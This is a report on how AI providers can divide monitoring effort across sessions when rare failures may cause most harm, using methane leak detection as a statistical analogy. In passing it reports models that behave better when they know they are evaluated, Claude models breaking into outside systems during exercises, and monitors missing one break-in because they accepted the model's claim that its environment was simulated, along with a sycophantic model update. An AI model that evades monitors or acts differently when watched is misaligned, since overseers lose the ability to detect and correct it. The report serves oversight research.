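# Allocating monitoring effort when a few rare failures of deployed AI cause most of the harm

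## The problem, the terms and a running example

Companies that run large language models monitor what the models write and do after release, both for customers and inside the company, to find failures that testing missed. The unit of monitoring is the session, which is one conversation or one run of an agent. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. A large provider handles millions of sessions a day, and nearly all of them are harmless. Close reading is expensive, so the provider can closely read only a tiny fraction of sessions and must choose which.

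How a provider allocates monitoring effort matters little if every failure does about the same damage, but a great deal if harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of events accounts for a large share of the total. A provider could then read transcripts every day for a year, fix hundreds of small faults, and never see the kind of failure that does most of the harm.

People read very little of what AI agents do inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published about its internal agents. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Only one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged, so people see about 0.0001% of the activity, or less. The comparable share for OpenAI's internal coding agents is 0.001%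 to 0.01%. Neither figure covers customer traffic.

A 2026 search by Anthropic illustrates how rare such failures can be. The company had discovered that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet. To look for more cases, it gathered about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and internal logs. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew of and nothing else as bad. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. An earlier, quicker search of some 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents because it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

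Most monitoring schemes have the same parts as this search. A screen is an automatic check that uses few resources and runs on every session to decide which ones get a closer look. Triage then ranks the flagged sessions and selects which to follow up. A review is a close examination of one session by a person or a strong model, and it uses far more resources than a screen. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which covers agents in fields such as audit, finance and health care, explains that triage is needed because, without a ranking by severity, analysts put as much effort into a trivial anomaly as into a critical failure. Screening, triage and review together are called tiered screening.

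A screen's catch rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-flag rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The catch rate is harder to measure because it depends on sessions that nobody read. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with Claude can disempower users, estimated it by running both a small screening model and the full classifiers, which use a larger model, on the same 5,000 conversations. The screener discarded 78% of the conversations, including 12% of those that the full classifiers marked as moderately or severely worrying. Its catch rate was therefore 88%, assuming the larger model's verdicts are right. A provider can also estimate the catch rate with planted failures, which are known failures that it inserts to see whether its monitoring catches them.

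A provider can also choose sessions for review without a screen. Uniform sampling gives every session the same chance of review. Stratified sampling divides sessions into groups, or strata, such as sessions where the agent has access to payments, and samples each at its own rate. Directed search looks for sessions with a particular cue. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for researchers who read transcripts, suggests checking runs that hit an error or a length limit, and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found an unintended shortcut. Even a provider that trusts its screen may keep a random share, which is the part of the review budget used for sessions drawn at random, regardless of the screen's result.

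### What the monitoring is for

How the provider should divide the money depends on its goal. There are at least four possible goals, and they call for different allocations.

One purpose of monitoring is to measure how much harm occurs. This requires a sample that the provider can scale up to all its traffic, so every session must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Most reviewed sessions will be harmless, but reviewing them is worthwhile for this purpose because the provider must count them to estimate the rate of harm.

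Stopping individual failures is a different job, and it requires coverage and speed. A reviewer who reads a session a week later can't prevent a failure that happened in it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes how OpenAI guards some of its models against biological misuse. A fast classifier checks all of those models' traffic for messages on dangerous topics, and for those messages a reasoning model then decides whether the user sees the answer. Money for stopping failures should go where each dollar prevents the most harm, so a session with no sign of danger should get only a cheap check like the classifier.

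A provider may care more about a recurring fault than about any single case of it. One repair can prevent every later failure with the same cause, so a handful of examples is enough and further ones add almost nothing. Reviews aimed at learning should therefore favour sessions that look unfamiliar. All four break-ins at Anthropic happened in exercises that one outside partner had built, and the company believes that isolating the exercises from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes part of the response, in which the company paused its riskier training environments for unreleased models for several weeks and kept some of them closed until staff could review them by hand.

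Another aim of monitoring is deterrence, which works on people who know that somebody may check. Oil and gas regulators use it. *A Policymaker’s Guide to Implementing Leak Detection and Repair for Methane Mitigation* (Humann-Guilleminot, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) advises inspectors to arrive with as little notice as possible, and argues that even a few visits a year push companies to keep up with their repairs. For deterrence, the unpredictability of a check matters more than the number of failures it finds. The prospect of a check might also deter a user from trying to misuse a model, but it is much less clear whether it would deter the model itself. Pistillo and colleagues point out that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly, and a model that is careful only while watched has not become safe. With this kind of problem in mind,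 Anthropic modified the monitoring classifier it used in some of its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

Tax audits show how two of these aims can conflict. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study with the US Internal Revenue Service on its own audit data, considers an agency that wants its audits to raise revenue but also needs an accurate estimate of how many people fail to comply. Auditing the returns that look most lucrative raises revenue and bothers fewer honest taxpayers, but those returns don't resemble the population, so an estimate based on them alone will be inaccurate. The study's method keeps the estimate unbiased and collects a comparable amount, but the estimate is noisier. An AI provider that reviews only what its screen flags has a worse version of this problem, because it never reviews the sessions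 that looked clean.

### How methane leaks are found

Methane is the main component of natural gas and a potent greenhouse gas. The oil and gas industry emits roughly a quarter of the methane from human activity, and much of it escapes by accident through worn valve packing, failed gaskets, loose fittings and tank hatches left open. Because the gas is invisible, many governments require operators to run leak detection and repair (LDAR) programmes, which send people to inspect sites at set intervals and have any leaks they find fixed.

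The standard instrument is a handheld camera for optical gas imaging. Methane absorbs infrared light in a narrow band, about 3.2 to 3.4 micrometres. The camera filters for that band, so a plume appears as a moving cloud if its temperature differs enough from the background. In good conditions the camera can detect a leak of a few grams an hour. Wind, rain and fog make leaks harder to detect. Experience also matters. Surveyors who have done more than 700 surveys can find up to twice as many leaks as less experienced ones, according to Humann-Guilleminot and colleagues.

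In a survey, at least two people follow a planned route past every component that the rules cover. One works the camera and looks at each part from several angles, while the other tags the leaks and keeps the record. Good practice is to attempt a repair within five days, then check it with the same method within 15 days of the repair. The work is slow, and *Can new mobile technologies enable fugitive methane reductions* (Fox et al., 2021) puts the price at $250 to $450 per facility, so surveying 500 facilities once costs $125,000 to $225,000. The rules in Alberta, Canada, cover tens of thousands of facilities and require surveys at some of them three times a year.

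Faster methods generally miss more small leaks, because an instrument's detection threshold, the smallest leak it finds reliably, tends to rise with the area it covers. Vehicles, drones and aircraft can check a whole site in one pass but often can't tell which component is leaking. Some satellites cover the globe daily in blocks of about 5.5 by 7 kilometres, which is enough detail to track regional trends. Others can trace a plume to a patch 30 metres across when clouds don't block the view. Satellites can find super-emitters, sources usually defined as emitting at least 100 kg an hour. That is more than 5,000 times the 19 grams an hour that US rules expect a handheld camera to detect. UCLA Law's *Methane remote sensing primer for policymakers* (2024) lists the huge 2015 leak at the Aliso Canyon gas storage site in California, where a satellite image confirmed an earlier aircraft measurement,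 and later leaks and well blowouts in Turkmenistan, Kazakhstan and Algeria.

Finding gas leaks is fairly similar to monitoring AI. There are many sites but few large leaks (about 5% of sources emit about half of the gas), and only a costly visit can show what is wrong and how to repair it. Some operators use the same method as AI companies. They screen every site quickly from a vehicle or the air, rank the sites by estimated emissions, and send the camera crew to the worst. Both kinds of screening can produce false flags. Much equipment vents gas by design, and a sensor that measures a whole site can't tell venting from a leak, much as a crude screen may mistake an authorised security test for an attack.

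The four aims also appear in this example. Companies keep separate accounts of their total emissions to measure how much gas they lose, but they use the LDAR surveys to find which parts need repair. Many repaired leaks come back because the operator fixed the immediate cause but not the root cause.

Differences between methane leaks and AI failures limit what an AI provider can borrow from leak inspection. A leak continues until someone repairs it, so an inspection that comes months late still saves gas, whereas a harmful session may end within a minute. A leak is more like a lasting fault in a model or the software around it, which keeps producing harmful sessions until someone finds the cause. Methane leaks are also measured in kilograms per hour, while harm from AI has no agreed unit. Finally, a model, unlike a valve, may behave better when it is being observed.

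Methane is still worth studying because people have measured and simulated the monitoring choices that AI providers now make largely without such evidence. For example, the University of Texas at Austin's *Fugitive Emissions Abatement Simulation Toolkit* lets operators and regulators compare programmes with different instruments, detection thresholds and survey frequencies before they pay for one.

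### The running example

From here on, this report illustrates the arithmetic with an imaginary provider. The example uses round, invented numbers, and none is an estimate for a real company.

The provider handles 10 million sessions a day and has $20,000 a day for monitoring. A review costs $20 and a screen costs $0.001 per session. The whole budget would buy 1,000 reviews. Screening every session would cost $10,000 and leave enough for 500 reviews. Both options would review a large share of sessions compared with the figures above. The 1,000 reviews would cover 0.01% of sessions, around a hundred times the share of agent activity inside Anthropic that people read.

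Its failures come in three classes. A minor failure might be a wrong answer that costs a customer a small refund. A serious one might be an agent deleting a small firm's records, and a severe one might be a break-in that shuts down a payment network.

| Class | How often | Harm per failure | Expected harm per day | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10,000 a day | $10 | $100,000 | 8% |
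| Serious | 10 a day | $10,000 | $100,000 | 8% |
| Severe | one every 100 days | $100 million | $1,000,000 | 83% |

Expected harm is the average number of failures per day times the harm each one does. It comes to $1.2 million a day, but on about 99 days in 100 no severe failure happens and the harm is around $200,000. Half of that comes from the minor failures that fill the complaint queue. Severe failures occur in one session in a billion.

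The bottom row of the table accounts for most of the total harm, and it is also the row a real provider would know least about. If a severe failure did $10 million of harm instead of $100 million, the three classes would each account for a third of the total, and the case for concentrating on the rarest one would be much weaker.

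## Finding out whether a few failures cause most of the harm

The example assumes that severe failures account for 83% of the imaginary provider's expected harm. A real provider has to check how much of its own expected harm comes from severe failures before it moves reviews away from ordinary sessions.

### Measuring concentration

The usual model for heavy-tailed sizes is the Pareto distribution, named after an economist who used it to describe incomes. The share of events larger than a size x is

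P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest size that the model covers and α is the tail index, which sets how quickly large events become rare. If α is 1, events above twice a given size are half as common as events above that size. If α is 2, they are a quarter as common. A lower α means a heavier tail.

The formula also gives the share of the total that the largest events hold. Call the largest fraction of events q, so that q = 0.05 for the top 5%. Those events all exceed the size m × q^(−1/α). In a Pareto distribution the average event above any cut-off is α/(α−1) times the cut-off, provided α is greater than 1. Multiplying that average by q, and dividing by the average of all events, leaves

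share held by the top q = q^(1−1/α)

| Tail index α | Top 5% hold | Top 1% hold | Top 0.1% hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 76% | 66% | 53% |
| 1.3 | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 14% | 5% | 1% |

Studies of methane often find that the largest 5% of leaks produce about 50% of emissions. With those numbers, the formula gives 1−1/α = ln 0.5 / ln 0.05 = 0.231, so α is about 1.3. Under the same formula, the largest 5% of those leaks, or one leak in 400 overall, produce about a quarter of all emissions, so no natural line separates the big leaks from the ordinary ones.

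The distribution has no finite mean when α is 1 or below, and no finite variance when α is 2 or below. An α of 1.3 therefore gives a finite mean and an infinite variance. Real leaks are limited in size, so their variance is finite, but it depends almost entirely on the few largest leaks, and the average converges very slowly as you add measurements.

To estimate α from data, an analyst can choose a threshold u and use only the k events above it. The Hill estimator is k divided by the sum of ln(x/u) over those events, where x is the cost of each event. Suppose a provider has four failures that cost more than $1,000, at $5,000, $2,500, $1,500 and $1,200. The logarithms add up to 3.11, so the estimate is 4/3.11, or about 1.3. Its standard error is roughly α/√k, which here is 0.64, so the analyst can't distinguish an extreme tail from a mild one with only four failures. Estimating α to within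 about 0.2 would take around 170 failures above the threshold. If only the top 5% of failures exceed the threshold, the analyst would have to work out the cost of about 3,400 failures.

### The evidence from gas leaks

The 5% figure comes from Brandt, Heath and Cooley's *Methane Leaks from Natural Gas Systems Follow Extreme Distributions* (2016). They gathered about 15,000 measurements from 17 field studies and one set of company reports to the US government, and found a heavy tail in every data set. The largest 5% of leaks typically emitted more than half of the gas. Leaks were more concentrated than rainfall, investment losses, crop insurance claims or personal incomes, but less so than flood insurance claims.

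Earlier work, including the US Environmental Protection Agency's, had often modelled leaks with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. This distribution is also lopsided, but its tail thins out faster than a Pareto tail. Brandt and colleagues fitted it to 34 categories of equipment, and a statistical test rejected the fit in 33 of them. They also drew 500 simulated samples from the fitted curves for the 20 largest data sets. The simulated top 5% rarely emitted as large a share as the real top 5%, because thousands of small leaks determine the fit and the few large ones hardly affect it. A provider that fits one smooth curve to all its priced failures would likewise risk underestimating the share of harm caused by the largest ones.

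Pooling data from different places also caused problems. Seven of the studies had measured leaks from threaded pipe connections. For 20 of the 21 possible pairs of these studies, the test indicated that the leaks came from different populations. Parts with the same name may have differed in design, the companies may have maintained them differently, or the researchers may have measured the leaks differently. Combining failures from several AI products to get a bigger sample could go wrong for the same reasons.

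The estimate of α also depends on whether the largest leaks are counted as a share of leaks or of all components. Only 0.5% to 2% of components leak measurably, so the top 5% of leaks come from fewer than one component in a thousand. If an analyst put 0.1% of components and 50% of emissions into the share formula, α would come out at 1.1 instead of 1.3 from the same data. The lower figure is misleading, since a Pareto distribution doesn't describe components that emit nothing. The running example has a similar ambiguity, because severe failures make up one in a million failures but occur in one in a billion sessions.

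### Why two large methane studies seem to disagree

Two more recent studies of the US oil and gas industry appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether a few sites matter most.

*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 aerial campaigns over six regions, which produce 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. Aircraft miss small leaks, so the team estimated those by simulation. In 11 of the 15 surveys, 0.05% to 1.66% of well sites produced 50% to 79% of well-site emissions. Sherwin said in the Los Angeles Times' *US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds* (2024) that roughly 1% of sites make about half of emissions in most cases. Taken at face value, that implies an α of about 1.2, a heavier tail than the 5% rule implies. Part of the difference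 arises because Sherwin's team counted sites, including those with little or no leakage, while Brandt and colleagues counted leaks. The team has since corrected the paper, so anyone reusing its numbers should start from *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*.

In *Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority*, Williams, Omara and colleagues (2025) compiled 1,901 ground-based measurements from 16 studies whose instruments could detect emissions of about 0.1 kg an hour. They used these to model all 673,940 active facilities in the contiguous United States in 2021. For each facility, the model drew at random whether it emitted a detectable amount and, for most types of facility, whether it belonged to the top 5% of emitters of its type. It then drew an emission rate from a curve fitted to similar facilities. From 500 runs, they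 estimated that 70% of emissions (95% confidence interval 61% to 81%) came from facilities emitting less than 100 kg an hour, the US threshold for a super-emitter.

Much of this conflict disappears once "few" has a fixed meaning. Williams and colleagues put total emissions at 1,668,000 kg an hour, and estimate that half of it comes from facilities emitting at least 25 kg an hour each. There can be at most 33,360 such facilities (834,000 divided by 25), which is 5% of the total. So even the study that stresses small sources implies that 5% of facilities or fewer make half of the emissions. Its figures for larger sources fit too. It estimates that 0.5% of facilities exceed 100 kg an hour and make 30% of emissions, which in a Pareto distribution gives an α of about 1.3. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share of facilities above the line at about 0.1%, which would give 1.2.)

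An anonymous referee made a similar point in the public review of Williams, Omara and colleagues' *Small emission sources disproportionately account for a large majority of total methane* (2024), the preprint of the same study. Earlier papers had mostly called a source a super-emitter if it was among the largest of its kind, but this one used a fixed threshold of 100 kg an hour. A small well can be among the worst small wells and still fall far below that threshold. Daniel Cusworth, who had led some of the aerial surveys, objected to the word "disproportionately". Small sites emit most of the methane because nearly all sites are small, so their share is roughly proportional to their numbers. The final title keeps the word but adds "in aggregate" before it.

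Researchers still disagree about quantities, and much of the disagreement concerns gas that the aircraft couldn't detect. In their supplement, Williams and colleagues (2025) compare two analyses of seven aerial campaigns, one by Cusworth's team and one by Sherwin's. The shares below are calculated from the emissions listed there.

| Campaign | Share of emissions seen from the air, Cusworth's analysis | Same, Sherwin's analysis |
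|---|---|---|
| Permian, 2019 | 59% | 81% |
| Permian, summer 2020 | 41% | 72% |
| Permian, summer 2021 | 40% | 64% |
| Permian, autumn 2021 | 61% | 61% |
| Uinta, 2020 | 18% | 41% |
| San Joaquin, autumn 2020 | 26% | 71% |
| San Joaquin, autumn 2021 | 12% | 52% |

In the San Joaquin basin in autumn 2020, the two teams nearly agreed on how much methane the aircraft had detected, at 5.6 and 6.4 tonnes an hour. But Cusworth's team estimated that smaller emissions added 16 tonnes an hour, while Sherwin's estimated 2.6. Cusworth's team subtracted the aircraft detections from a satellite-based estimate of the region's total. Sherwin's team used an equipment model for wells and official emission factors for facilities such as compressor stations. The satellite total can include methane from farms and landfills, although these campaigns covered regions where oil and gas dominated. The official factors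 are part of a government inventory whose total, by Sherwin's estimate, is about a third of real emissions. That total may be low mainly because the inventory misses large leaks, in which case the factors for small ones could still be about right.

The teams also treated intermittent sources differently. If an aircraft passed a site only once, Sherwin's team counted the site as always emitting if the aircraft detected a plume and as never emitting if it didn't. Cusworth's team used sources with more passes to estimate how often such a source was active. Sherwin's rule should give about the right regional total on average, because overcounting the sites that were emitting makes up for missing the ones that weren't. But it makes emissions look more concentrated than they are over a year. If ten sites each leak a tenth of the time, a single pass over each will tend to find about one leaking,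 and the rule will count that site as leaking constantly and the others as never leaking.

I expect the ground-based study to have the opposite weakness, since its largest measurement was 1,360 kg an hour and it relied on fitted curves for anything bigger.

 

Those curves were log-normal, which Brandt and colleagues found too thin in the tail. Fitting the top 5% of emitters separately partly addresses this problem. However, the team had only 20 measurements of processing plants and 50 of transmission and storage compressor stations, too few to fit the top 5% separately. These facilities are among those that emit most on average.

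Other measurements mostly support the larger role for small sources. An aircraft laser that can detect sources of about 3 kg an hour produced a distribution similar to that of the ground-based model. In Romania, based on 178 site measurements, oil production sites emitting less than 100 kg an hour accounted for an estimated 78% of emissions. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, surveyed regions with 70% of US onshore production. Its instrument can single out only sources above about 200 kg an hour, so the survey improves the estimate of total emissions but doesn't settle how the rest is divided among smaller sites.

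In *Sampling variability under extreme skewness*, Daniels and Hammerling (2026) compared the two sets of estimates in six basins and concluded that researchers still need to reconcile them. The ground-based estimates gave more weight to sources under 100 kg an hour in every basin except the Denver-Julesburg in Colorado, so the answer may also depend on the place.

The remaining dispute matters more for designing a monitoring programme than the agreement that emissions are heavy-tailed. On Williams's estimate, a satellite that detects only sources above 200 kg an hour would detect about 21% of US emissions, even if it covered every site. So even when harm is highly concentrated, most of it can fall below a particular screen's detection threshold.

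### What is known about harm from AI

No comparable measurements seem to exist for AI. Estimating a tail index would require a list of failures from a known amount of traffic, with an estimate of the harm each one caused, and no developer appears to have published such a list.

Public incident databases are poor evidence of whether a few failures cause most of the harm. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies heavily on news coverage, so it leaves out minor failures such as a wrong answer that wastes ten minutes. Without an estimate of these small harms, such a database would make harm look concentrated whether or not it was. An entry may also concern one person or a whole country, and most entries don't quantify the damage.

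Developers' reports on misuse describe cases in which a handful of accounts among millions did serious damage, but they can't show what share of the total harm those accounts caused. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a state-sponsored group that had used the same product against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Companies choose such cases for publication because they are serious, and the reports don't add up the harm from everyone else.

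Anthropic's transcript search comes closer, because the number of transcripts searched is known. All the break-ins came from one outside partner's exercises, so they were extremely concentrated by source. But the company was searching for one kind of serious event, mostly in tests and internal work, and it didn't estimate the damage or count minor failures. The search therefore can't show that this kind of failure causes more harm than the rest.

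Harm can also cluster by model version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. The fault reached users worldwide at once, and most of its effects would have been too small for anyone to report.

A provider therefore has to begin with a guess. A heavy tail is a reasonable guess, given the other kinds of loss that Brandt and colleagues compared with gas leaks, but those losses are little help in estimating how heavy the tail is for a particular AI product.

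### When every copy has the same flaw

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a prompt that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. A flaw in a shared tool or system prompt will probably affect every copy that uses it. Failures are therefore correlated, which means that when one copy fails, others are more likely to fail too. Gas valves of the same design, by contrast, wear out separately.

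Suppose the imaginary provider averages 100 failures of some type a day. If the failures are independent, the daily number will usually be between 80 and 120. Now suppose faulty updates cause them instead, with no failures on 99 days out of 100 and 10,000 on the other day. The average is still 100 a day, but the standard deviation is about 1,000 instead of 10.

In general, if n sessions each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

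nσ² × [1 + (n−1)ρ]

The correlation in this example is only about 0.001. No one would notice it by comparing pairs of sessions, yet with 10 million sessions it multiplies the variance by nearly 10,000.

When failures share a cause, a provider should count them as one event. Ten thousand failures that cost $10 each look harmless in a list of sessions, but if one bug caused them all, they are a single $100,000 event. A few causes may therefore account for most of the harm even when no single session accounts for much of it.

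### The case that small harms dominate

The possibility that many small failures together cause much of the harm deserves as much attention. In the United States, for example, about 542,000 low-producing well sites emit an average of only 1.3 kg of methane an hour each, yet Williams and colleagues attribute 44% of the industry's emissions to them.

AI could have a similar pattern. Severe failures cost the imaginary provider an expected $1 million a day, or ten cents for each of 10 million sessions. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, ten cents is the value of 12 seconds. So if padding or small mistakes wasted 12 seconds in the average session, the loss would equal that from the severe failures, and it would not appear in any incident report. Harms such as gradual dependence on a chatbot are harder to value in dollars and might be larger.

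Estimates for severe failures are also much less certain than those for small ones. In the example, severe failures account for a third of expected harm if each costs $10 million, but 98% if each costs $1 billion. A provider might have no evidence to tell which cost is more accurate. Its safeguards may also limit how severe a failure can be, for instance by capping how much money an agent can move without approval.

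However, a provider can often measure small harms from ordinary use with little effort, and can reduce many of them by improving the product, without closely reviewing individual sessions. An irreversible break-in needs different treatment even if its expected harm is the same. The argument about small harms is a good reason to measure ordinary failures before neglecting them, but by itself it doesn't show that close review is the best way to reduce them.

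### Checking one's own data

A provider with some record of past failures can test the premise as follows.

1. Choose what counts as one event, and do the analysis twice, once by session and once by underlying cause. Grouping by account or model version may reveal further concentration.

2. Keep the denominators separate. "The worst 1% of failures" and "the worst 1% of sessions" are very different groups when most sessions are harmless.

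3. Put all harms in one unit, such as dollars or hours lost, and give each a low and a high estimate. Where a price would be arbitrary, rank the failures by severity instead, though a ranking can't yield a tail index.

4. Write down what the record would miss. Complaints leave out harms that users don't notice, and a screen leaves out whatever it fails to flag. Estimate the missing harm separately instead of entering it as zero.

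5. Sort the events by size and work out the share held by the top 5%, the top 1% and the largest single event. In the methane data, the largest source's share of the total helped to predict how many sites a survey needed. Daniels and Hammerling found that a sample of 200 sites from one version of the Denver-Julesburg data would underestimate average emissions 72% of the time.

6. Estimate α from the largest events only, and repeat the calculation with several thresholds. If the answer moves a lot, or rests on a dozen events, treat it as a rough guess. An α above 2 would mean that the top 5% hold less than about 22% of the total, and the case for chasing rare failures would be weaker.

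7. Compare products and model versions before pooling them. A new model may fail in ways that the old data don't contain.

8. Remove the largest event and recalculate, then put it back at ten times its size. If the best use of the budget changes, the provider should choose a plan that works tolerably in both cases.

9. Consider how the record would look if the worst type of failure simply hadn't happened yet. In about three months out of four, the imaginary provider would have no severe failures at all. Its records for such a month would list roughly 300,000 minor failures and 300 serious ones, with each group costing $3 million. The data would already look heavy-tailed, with 0.1% of failures causing half of the recorded harm, while leaving out five-sixths of the harm it should expect.

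## What a uniform random sample can and cannot show

Random review can find failures missing from a provider's records, because a session's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed a problem.

### The case for random review

Uniform sampling gives unbiased estimates, meaning that they average out to the true number across all the samples the provider could have drawn. A single estimate can still be wrong. Suppose the imaginary provider spends its whole budget on 1,000 random reviews a day. Each of its 10 million sessions then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, so each failure in the sample stands for 10,000 overall. If reviewers find two minor failures, the estimate for that day is 20,000, twice the true number. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) uses "unbiased" in this sense for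 classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories.

The estimates are also comparable over time. When a provider improves its screen, the number of flagged failures goes up even if the model is no worse. The failure rate in a random sample doesn't depend on the screen, so a rise too large for chance to explain means the model or its users have changed.

A random sample can also turn up failures that nobody predicted, because a strange failure has the same chance of selection as a familiar one. The sample also gives a rough estimate of how often unseen kinds of failure occur, using a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If five kinds of failure each turn up exactly once in 10,000 randomly chosen sessions, then roughly five in every 10,000 sessions contain a kind that reviewers haven't seen yet. The formula doesn't estimate how harmful those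 kinds are.

A uniform random sample is also harder to evade. A user who learns which words trigger a screen can avoid them, but looking harmless doesn't lower the chance of a random review.

Finally, outsiders can check the result. If the provider commits to a list of sessions before a public lottery supplies the random number for the draw, an auditor can repeat it and reread some of the sessions. To check an estimate based on flagged sessions, the auditor would also need to know how many failures the screen missed.

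### The chance of seeing a failure

Let p be the share of sessions that contain a certain kind of failure. One random review has a probability of 1−p of not finding one. The probability that n reviews all find nothing is (1−p)^n, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1−p)^n

When p is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures in the sample. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 63% if np is 1 and 95% if np is 3.

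| Class | Share of sessions | Average wait for one in the sample | Chance of at least one in a day | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Serious | 1 in a million | 1,000 days | 0.1% | 31% |
| Severe | 1 in a billion | 1 million days | 0.0001% | 0.04% |

A million days is about 2,700 years. In the first 1,000 days, the provider would have about 10,000 serious failures and ten severe ones, and its reviewers could expect to read one of the serious ones. With ten times the budget, they could expect to read a severe one after about 270 years.

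Developers face the same difficulty when they test a model before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a developer who expects a million queries has to account for the one-in-a-million query. A test on 3,000 random queries would have a 0.3% chance of including such a query.

The formula still works when many failures share a cause, because it requires only a random sample. If a faulty update causes 10,000 failures in one day, that day's 1,000 reviews have a 63% chance of including at least one. If a fault causes 100 failures a day, it takes 100 days of reviews to reach the same chance. So a random sample can reveal a sudden, widespread fault on the day it appears, if someone reads the sample promptly.

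A reviewer also has to recognise the failure. If reviewers recognise only a share r of the failures they read, p in the formula becomes rp. For some failures r may be close to zero, and a larger sample doesn't help if every reviewer would pass the failure as harmless. Anthropic tested new offline monitors, which check transcripts after the fact, on the three break-ins it had studied in depth. The monitors missed the break-in by its Mythos 5 model because they accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

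### What a clean sample rules out

Most samples will contain no failures of the worst kind. To see what such a result rules out, find the failure rate at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so after n reviews with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would contain no failures. One failure in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

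After 1,000 reviews that find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% of sessions, or 30,000 failures a day. A full year of reviews that find none lowers it to about 82 a day. That bound is useless for severe failures, such as an agent shutting down a payment network, because the provider would already know if 82 of them were happening every day.

Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million takes 3 million reviews that find no such failure. At 1,000 reviews a day, this would take the provider more than eight years and cost $60 million. For one in a billion, the reviews would cost $60 billion. The provider would replace its model many times during even the eight-year review. The bound applies only to the models and period sampled, so a faulty update the following week could raise the failure rate above it.

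*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002% of completions (single outputs of the model). To support a bound that low with a random sample, reviewers would have to check 1.5 million completions and find no dishonesty, which would cost $30 million at $20 per review. An automated monitor can examine that many completions, but its figure excludes any dishonesty it failed to recognise.

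### Why average harm is harder to estimate

A random sample estimates how often failures happen much better than it estimates how much harm they do. Each session adds either zero or one to a count, so no single session can distort the result. In a year of 365,000 random reviews, the imaginary provider would find about 365 minor failures, with a standard error of 19, or 5%.

Even a count is noisy when failures are rare, which is why Marsigli and Lopez de Haro call plain random sampling inefficient. The rarest errors in their six data sets occurred in 0.44% of cases. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about four errors on average, with a standard deviation of about two. Reducing the standard error of the estimated rate to a tenth of the true rate would take about 23,000 cases.

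Average harm is much harder to estimate, because one session can outweigh all the others. A uniform random sample gives an unbiased estimate, but the estimate is almost never close to the true figure. The imaginary provider's true average is 12 cents a session, or $1.2 million a day. In about 69% of years, its sample would include no serious or severe failure. The provider would then estimate harm from minor failures alone, at one cent a session or $100,000 a day, a twelfth of the true figure. In about one year in 2,700, the sample would include a severe failure, and the estimate would jump to at least $2.7 billion a day.

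The tail index α, which is lower for heavier tails, determines how slowly an average settles down. If the variance is finite, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. In a Pareto distribution with α between 1 and 2, the error depends mainly on the largest event in the sample. The largest of n events tends to grow in proportion to n^(1/α), and dividing by n gives its effect on the average:

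typical error ∝ n^(1/α) / n = 1 / n^(1−1/α)

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times the data. With an α of 1.3, as in the methane data, that is about 20 times. Reducing the error to a tenth would take more than 21,000 times the data, compared with 100 times when the variance is finite. These figures are very sensitive to α. Halving the error takes 8 times the data when α is 1.5 and about 2,000 times when it is 1.1.

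Real harms have some upper limit, so their variance is finite and the ordinary rule applies once the sample is large enough. But the imaginary provider, whose worst failure costs $100 million, would still need about 2.8 billion reviews to reduce the standard error to half the true average.

A provider can still use a random sample to measure ordinary harm if it caps the harm it counts per session, for example at $1,000. It then has to estimate the harm above the cap in some other way.

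### Measuring failures and catching them

The accuracy of an estimated failure rate depends far more on the number of sessions reviewed than on the share of traffic they cover. A random sample of 1,000 sessions estimates the rate of minor failures about equally well whether the provider handles 10 million sessions or 10 billion. But the chance of catching any individual failure depends on the share reviewed, which here is 0.01%. Even if reviewers could undo all the harm in every session they read, they would prevent an expected $120 of harm a day at a cost of $20,000.

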